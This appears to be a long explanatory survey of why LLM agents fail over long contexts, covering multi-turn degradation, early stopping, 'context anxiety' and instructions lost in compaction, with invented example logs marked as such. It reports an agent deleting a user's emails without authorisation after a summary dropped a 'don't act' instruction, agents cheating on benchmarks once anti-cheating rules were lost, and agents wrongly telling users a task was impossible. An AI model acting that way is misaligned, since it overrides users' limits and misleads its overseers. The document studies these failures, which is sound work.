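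GPT-4o also rated how closely each final reply followed the reasoning of the one before it. Most followed it closely, and to about the same degree whether the final answer was right or wrong. Chen and colleagues call this tendency to keep to earlier reasoning, whether or not it is still valid, contextual inertia. It resembles the conversational inertia that Wan and colleagues found in agents. The tendency does harm only when the earlier reasoning is bad, so poisoning and distraction are two parts of one failure here. Poisoning refers to the false or outdated answer, and distraction to the habit of continuing from it.

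A second version of the test is relevant to clash. The user began with a complete problem that contained wrong numbers, then corrected them one at a time. The user's messages contradicted one another, but all four small open models scored higher than when the user only added details. Qwen2.5 7B, for instance, scored 66.9% with corrections and 63.8% with additions. An explicit contradiction is evidently not what makes split prompts difficult. The comparison is imperfect, because a complete problem shows the model from the start how to set up the calculation.

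Chen and colleagues then trained models to depend less on bad history, leaving the conversations unchanged. The reward for a final reply was

R = V + αL,

where V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and α is a small weight. L measures how likely the untrained model would have been to write the same reply if it had received the whole problem in one message. (It is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the reply's tokens.) The reward therefore favours replies that look as though the conversation had never happened.

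Training raised Qwen2.5 7B's score on split mathematics problems from 63.8% to 85.7%. Before training, it scored 73% as high on split problems as on complete ones, and afterwards it scored equally well on both. The trained model still followed good histories closely but followed bad ones less. Its score on split programming tasks, which were not part of the training, rose only from 31.2% to 35.0%.

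### Ambiguity in the user's messages

Liu, Zhu and colleagues offer a different explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026). A user who adds a fragment may mean that the last answer was wrong, while the model takes the fragment as approval and carries on. They argue that when a message is ambiguous, a model assumes what an average user would want, and that a larger model only gets better at guessing what the average user wants.

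In the paper's remedy, a second model reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request, which then goes to the model that answers. The second model follows rules drawn from a few earlier failures. The table shows average scores on the four kinds of task whose answers are either right or wrong.

| Model | Complete request | Split over turns | Split, then rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
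| GPT-4o mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(For GPT-5.2's complete requests the paper prints an average of 92.7, but the four scores behind it average 91.1.)

The middle column shows that models newer than those of early 2025 still had the problem. The last column can't show that ambiguity causes it, because the rewriting removed the model's earlier replies along with any ambiguity. The answering model received only the rewritten request, and one of the rules told the rewriting model to ignore what the assistant had said. To separate the two causes, Liu and colleagues would have needed to test clearer messages with the earlier replies still in place.

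Two results count against ambiguity as the main cause. When Laban and colleagues gave models the same fragments as a list, the models did nearly as well as with the original request, so the fragments were clear enough when read together. After Chen and colleagues' training, Qwen2.5 7B did as well on split mathematics problems as on complete ones, even though the user's messages were no clearer than before. Ambiguity may still matter early in a conversation, when a model has to decide whether to answer or ask for clarification. Real users are also likely to be vaguer than simulated ones, who always supply every detail eventually.

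### A smaller effect in question answering

The 39% figure does not apply to every kind of task. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) split 750 questions that require combining several facts and tested ten models on them. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. When the models had no documents to consult, their average score fell from 23.0 to 19.0, a relative decline of 17%.

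More than half of this decline appeared even without a multi-turn conversation. The score fell by 2.5 points when the models received all the pieces in a single message, and by another 1.5 when they received the pieces over several turns. Without the single-message version, Handa and Azad would have had to attribute the whole loss to the conversation.

These questions have short answers, so a model has little earlier work to revise. The scoring also counted the best answer in each conversation, which hides cases where a model gave the right answer and later abandoned it. The real harm may therefore be larger than 1.5 points.

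When the models could search for documents, with all of the user's messages so far as the query, splitting the question lowered scores by an average of 11.7% and raised unreliability by 47%. Doing well on complete questions did not prevent a drop. GPT-5.6 Luna, which had the highest scores, lost an average of 5.4 points, while Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7.

### One log under all four names

Breunig does not claim that the four categories are mutually exclusive. One stretch of an agent's log can meet all four definitions, as in this invented example, where a coding agent is repairing a program that adds up monthly sales.

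| Call | What enters the context |
|---|---|
| 8 | The agent's note that the bug is in dates.py, when it is really in totals.py |
| 9–20 | Six small edits to dates.py, each followed by the same failed test |
| 21 | A guide to time zones, which turned up in a search and which the task does not require |
| 22 | A test report that traces the error to totals.py |
| 23 | A seventh edit to dates.py, which adds a time-zone conversion |

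The seventh edit could be due to poisoning, because the agent is still acting on its false note, or to distraction, because it has just made six similar edits. The time-zone conversion comes from a guide the agent did not need, which suggests confusion. The note and the test report also name different files, which is a clash. Nothing in the log supports one category over the others.

One failure can also cause another. If the false note caused the six edits, poisoning produced the repetitive history that now makes distraction more likely. The Gemini report describes a similar link in the Pokémon agent, in a passage Breunig quotes, where a model with a poisoned context can become "fixated on achieving impossible or irrelevant goals". Breunig adds that such an agent repeats its behaviour in pursuit of a goal it cannot reach. The repetition looks like distraction, although a false goal started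 it.

### Telling the causes apart by intervention

A better way to diagnose the failure is to change the log and see what happens. The experimenter stops the agent after call 22, makes one change that keeps the context the same length, and lets the agent continue. Suppose the experimenter runs each version 200 times and counts a run as a success if the agent repairs totals.py within ten calls. The results below are invented.

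| Change to the log | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| The note names totals.py | 75% |
| The note only explains how to run the tests | 55% |
| The six failed edits differ in wording and approach | 30% |
| A guide to image formats replaces the guide to time zones | 22% |

The corrected note gives the agent the answer, so comparing the false note with it exaggerates the harm the false note does. Compared with the neutral note, which is a fairer baseline, that harm is 35 points. Varying the edits gains 10 points, which is just outside what chance would produce with 200 runs per version. The two-point difference from replacing the guide is well within chance. The new guide is also irrelevant, so this version tests only whether material about dates is more harmful than other clutter.

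Removing the false note also removes the contradiction with the test report. To separate the effects of poisoning from those of clash, the experimenter needs versions in which the report omits the error's location.

| | Report names totals.py | Report gives no location |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral note | 55% | 40% |
| False note | 20% | 5% |

In this example, the false note costs 35 points whether or not the report contradicts it. The contradiction itself does no additional damage:

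(55 − 20) − (40 − 5) = 0.

If the false note had lowered success by 35 points with the informative report but only 10 without it, the contradiction would account for the other 25. Removing the true side of the contradiction lowers success from 20% to 5%.

Changing one thing at a time can miss a cause. If the false note and the guide to time zones would each be enough to keep the agent working on dates.py, changing only one wouldn't stop it, so neither would seem to matter. The experimenter would have to change both. Testing every combination of four changes takes 2⁴ = 16 versions, or 3,200 runs at 200 per version.

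The starting point also affects what a rerun can measure. A rerun from call 22 keeps the six failed edits even when the note is neutral, so it measures only the note's remaining effect at that stage. A rerun from call 8 would also show whether the note had caused the edits.

The same method would help with split prompts. In the snowball conversation, an experimenter could replace the reply "3 hours" with "3 hours if none melt", and add a few neutral words to the original so that the two versions are the same length. The new reply stays true and consistent with the rest of the conversation after the user mentions the melting. If the model gets the right answer more often with the new reply than with the lengthened original, the false statement was part of the problem. If it still arrives at 4.2 hours just as often, poisoning and clash can't be the reason, and it's likelier that the model keeps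 building on whatever it calculated first.

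## Failures that the four categories leave out

Breunig attributes each kind of failure to something in the context: an error, a long history, superfluous material or a contradiction. Agents also fail in long runs where none of these is clearly the cause. They may stop too soon, miscopy a correct figure, or break a rule that has dropped out of their context. Widening one of the four categories could cover each case, but a wider definition may no longer help developers know what to look for in a log.

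### Stopping before the context window is full

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer hard questions by searching the web or a fixed collection of documents. They tested four open models with context windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. A judge model read each agent's last reasoning and sorted the runs by whether the agent gave up, answered while admitting doubts, answered confidently, or reached a limit without answering.

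Many agents gave up or offered a tentative wrong answer long before the context window was full. The table shows how often this happened, as a share of all runs. BrowseComp and xbench-DeepSearch use the live web, and BrowseComp-Plus uses the fixed collection.

| Model | BrowseComp, gave up | BrowseComp, doubtful wrong answer | BrowseComp, both | BrowseComp-Plus, both | xbench-DeepSearch, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
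| GLM-4.7 | 38.6% | 19.6% | 58.2% | 26.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 19.8% | 33.6% | 53.4% | 24.0% | 20.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 5.2% | 48.2% | 53.4% | 26.3% | 22.2% |
| GLM-5.0 | 18.6% | 26.2% | 44.8% | 15.3% | 14.4% |

No BrowseComp run ended because the agent reached its context limit or its 100-turn limit. About two-thirds of Qwen's doubtful answers were right on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 6% on BrowseComp.

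Stopping early makes sense if a question is beyond the model. To check whether the questions were too hard, Xia and colleagues grouped them by how often the model solved them in five attempts: at least 80% of the time, 40% to 80%, or less than 40%. Giving up and doubtful wrong answers were common among the failed runs even in the two easier groups, especially on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus. In the easiest group, the model failed each question at most once in five attempts, so early stopping loses few answers there, but the model was clearly able to find them.

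Telling the agents to continue hardly helped. After up to two such prompts, GLM-4.7's combined rate on BrowseComp fell from 58.2% to 57.8%, and Qwen's from 53.4% to 53.0%.

Shortening the history had a much larger effect. When Qwen summarised its history at 32,000 tokens, the rate fell from 53.4% to 2.4%, and correct answers rose from 35.0% to 46.6%. But 38.0% of runs ended without an answer, up from none, presumably because they used up their turns. So most of the runs that would have stopped early searched for longer and still failed. The average run made 58 tool calls instead of 22, so the extra searching may account for much of the gain.

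Distraction is the closest of Breunig's categories, because the agent's history seems to influence its decision to stop. Among runs of similar length, agents stopped early more often when more of their steps showed failed attempts or no progress. Among runs with a similar share of such steps, agents stopped early more often in the longer ones. But hard questions could cause both the failed attempts and the early stop, and the researchers did not replace the failed searches with other text of the same length.

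Breunig's distracted agent repeats itself, while these agents quit. Reducing one behavior can increase the other. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to stop looping, it also began to end tasks sooner. If distraction covered both, a developer could no longer tell from the diagnosis whether the agent should stop sooner or keep going. Confusion fits less well because it involves superfluous context, whereas a record of failed searches shows which leads the agent has already ruled out.

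### Whether context anxiety has to do with context

Models might also stop because they expect to run out of tokens. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "context anxiety" for when a model expresses worry that a task will exceed its token limit, although it has enough tokens. The paper credits the term to Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin and used the term to describe changes in Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour near its token limits.

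The main test was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the model had to write out every move. Six models received puzzles with 2 to 12 disks. Judge models then searched the six models' reasoning for statements that the answer would be too long to write out.

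Adjusted for the model and the number of disks, accuracy was 15 points lower when such statements appeared. The researchers attribute 73.4% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures to context anxiety, but only 5.1% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Compared with the consensus of three human annotators, the detector had a false-positive rate of 21% and a false-negative rate of 20%.

These puzzles do not measure an effect of accumulated context. The prompt is short and there is no history, so only the length of the required answer varies. The relevant limit is also a cap on the model's output, which is separate from the context window. For the largest puzzles, some of the worry may have been justified. Igbinedion and colleagues estimate that Claude models need about 25 tokens per move, which makes about 102,000 tokens for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk puzzle. The cap for both Claude models was 64,000. (The paper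 also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 2% of these puzzles, so the estimate may be too high.)

The proposed cause is uncertain too. Models that expressed the worry overestimated the length of their answers by about 24%, while the others underestimated it by 19%. But the researchers asked for these estimates after the models had answered, so the results don't show that wrong estimates made the models give up.

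Training reduced the behaviour. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B on correct solutions without such worries, using only puzzles with an even number of disks. The detected rate fell from 28% to 12% on five-disk puzzles and from 63% to 34% on seven-disk puzzles.

One could test for an effect of context by putting the same puzzle after a long history, or by changing what the agent is told about its remaining context. One remedy in *LOCA-bench* does the latter, telling the agent after each tool call how much of its context window is left. In an environment of 128,000 tokens, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's success rate from 21.3% to 33.3% and GPT-5.2's from 38.7% to 41.3%. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate fell from 10.7% to 4.0%, a difference of only five tasks out of 75. Its runs also became shorter, as one would expect if the notice made it hurry.

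None of the four definitions covers a model misjudging how much space is left in its context window. The model can make this mistake on the first call, and even when nothing in the text is false, unnecessary or contradictory.

### Larger environments in LOCA-bench

*LOCA-bench* studies agents whose context does grow. Its 15 tasks include compiling an exam timetable from a university's course site and emails. The instructions stay the same while the environment gets larger, with more courses, messages or products. An environment's size is the number of tokens an agent would receive if it read everything relevant. Each score below is the percentage of 75 tasks that the agent completed, rounded to a whole number.

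| Model | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 96,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96 | 84 | 84 | 65 | 45 | 34 | 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72 | 71 | 60 | 52 | 44 | 39 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64 | 57 | 40 | 36 | 32 | 21 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 79 | 80 | 61 | 45 | 16 | 11 | 7 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 69 | 63 | 43 | 28 | 23 | 20 | 5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 76 | 69 | 43 | 28 | 15 | 11 | 5 |
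| Kimi K2, thinking | 75 | 56 | 39 | 25 | 13 | 8 | 3 |

Some of the decline comes from lost text, because the harness cut off the oldest part of a history when it outgrew the model's context window. Claude's window held only 200,000 tokens. Truncation is unlikely to explain the decline for GPT-5.2 and Gemini, whose average runs stayed well within their windows at every environment size. But larger environments also make the task bigger. A timetable with more exams needs more lookups and more correct entries, so the scores do not isolate the effect of context length.

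The paper describes four kinds of failure in long runs and gives one example of each, but it doesn't count how often they occur. The agent that checked only 100 catalogue items is its example of insufficient exploration. Its example of weaker reasoning is an agent that took exam dates from course announcements and ignored those in emails. A third agent missed a constraint. It was told to keep a file's column names, but it never opened the file and wrote "A_conversion_pct" instead of "A_conversion %". The last example is a copying error. An agent correctly retrieved a machine's vibration reading of 1.61, then wrote 2.46 in its code. The normal maximum was 2.0, so the agent reported a healthy machine as faulty.

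Some broader evidence suggests that agents explore too little. When the environment doubled from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2's average number of tool calls fell from 48 to 42, and Gemini's from 38 to 34. An agent can filter data with a query instead of reading it all, but twice the material is still unlikely to need fewer calls.

Context poisoning happens when an agent keeps relying on an error in its context. The copying error put a false number there, which could be the start of poisoning, but the first wrong number was enough to spoil the report. If that counted as poisoning, so would every factual mistake an agent wrote down.

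The missed column names and the ignored emails could be classed as confusion if everything else in the environment counted as superfluous material. Some of it was planted as a distraction, but much of the rest, such as the additional exams, was part of the job. Counting that as superfluous would make confusion another name for poor performance in a long context.

One remedy is to have the agent write a program that calls the tools, so that only the program's result enters the context rather than all the tools' output. This helped every model the researchers tried it on. At 128,000 tokens, it raised GPT-5.2's score from 38.7% to 49.3% and DeepSeek's from 10.7% to 24.0%. But such a program can also go through every page of a catalogue automatically, so a shorter context may not be the only reason for the improvement.

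### Information that compaction removes

Compaction can cause a failure whose source is no longer in the context. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) calls this a new failure mode because the model never again receives what the summary leaves out.

*KVMem* (2026), a paper on very long agent histories, explains why no summary can be completely safe. Let C(H) be the summary of a history H. Since a summary is shorter than what it replaces, two different histories can have the same one:

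C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂.

Suppose two coding sessions are identical except that in one the user forbids changes to totals.py. If both summaries only say to repair the failing test, the agent cannot tell whether it may change that file. To prevent this, a summary would have to keep everything that might matter later, and nobody knows in advance what that is. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that exact values and exceptions are lost first. For example, a summary might record that a cancer drug acts on several enzymes but omit the measurements of how strongly it acts on each.

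Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, showed how such a loss can lead to a harmful action. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. The harness then summarised the history, and the agent received a message to continue, which did not authorise any deletions. It deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

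The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Agents deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted it (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). When the user's next message repeated the instruction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13 with the same summaries. The missing instruction therefore explains much, but not all, of the harm. In one session, the summary also described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, which is false and therefore a case of poisoning. The comparison with the period before compaction is less controlled, because the message to continue came only after compaction.

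Frontier models also lose rules when they summarise their context. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* examined summaries from a task in which agents rebuild a program from scratch. The original prompt contained three rules against cheating, and the summarising prompt asked the model to preserve such constraints. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first summary and 1.93 by the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. Some of the increase between the first and tenth summaries may be because more of the later summaries came from the two GPT models, which lost more rules than Claude and could summarise 15 to 28 times in a run.

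Benchmark scores can hide these losses. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction began at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. But on a test of reproducing research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 with the earliest compaction and about 0.60 when compaction began at 260,000 tokens or later. An agent can reread its files to find out what it has built, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. Agents started cheating before the first summary, so the lost rules did not explain why they started.

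In 44 real coding sessions, summaries preserved 81% of the users' 269 requirements. They lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. In a harsher test by Wang and colleagues, only 17% of planted instructions survived on average. That test used mostly small open models and many long histories made by joining separate conversations on similar topics. It also included two methods that do not write summaries, and these kept almost nothing.

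Classifying incomplete summaries as poisoning would make every compacted context poisoned, because every summary is incomplete. The missing "probably" in Kwon's experiment shows fairly well where poisoning ends. Dropping that word left a false sentence in the memory that someone could find and correct, but when a summary drops a whole instruction, every remaining sentence may be true. Pruning and summarising, two of Breunig's remedies, can themselves cause an instruction to be lost this way.

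Summaries can also affect which tools an agent uses. In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a simulated shop whose tools changed between versions. Some agents received summaries of their experience with earlier versions. With these summaries, a larger share of Claude Opus 4.5's failures were "missed tool discovery", in which the agent tells the user that it can't do something although a suitable tool is available. Its average success rate fell from 48.5% to 45.8%, while DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 50.0% to 56.6%.

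This is weak evidence of harm from missing information, because the current tools were still available to the agent. Li and colleagues suggest that the summaries gave it outdated beliefs about which tools existed, which would be closer to poisoning or clash. But that doesn't explain why the shift was especially marked in the original version of the shop, where, according to the paper's description of the method, there was no earlier experience to summarise.

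Lost instructions have a fairly simple remedy. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any lasting instructions to a separate list, and add that list to the summary. The list kept more than 90% of the planted instructions. On questions with two possible answers, the share of answers that followed the instructions rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The list covers only what the user says, so the summary could still omit an exact value from a test report.
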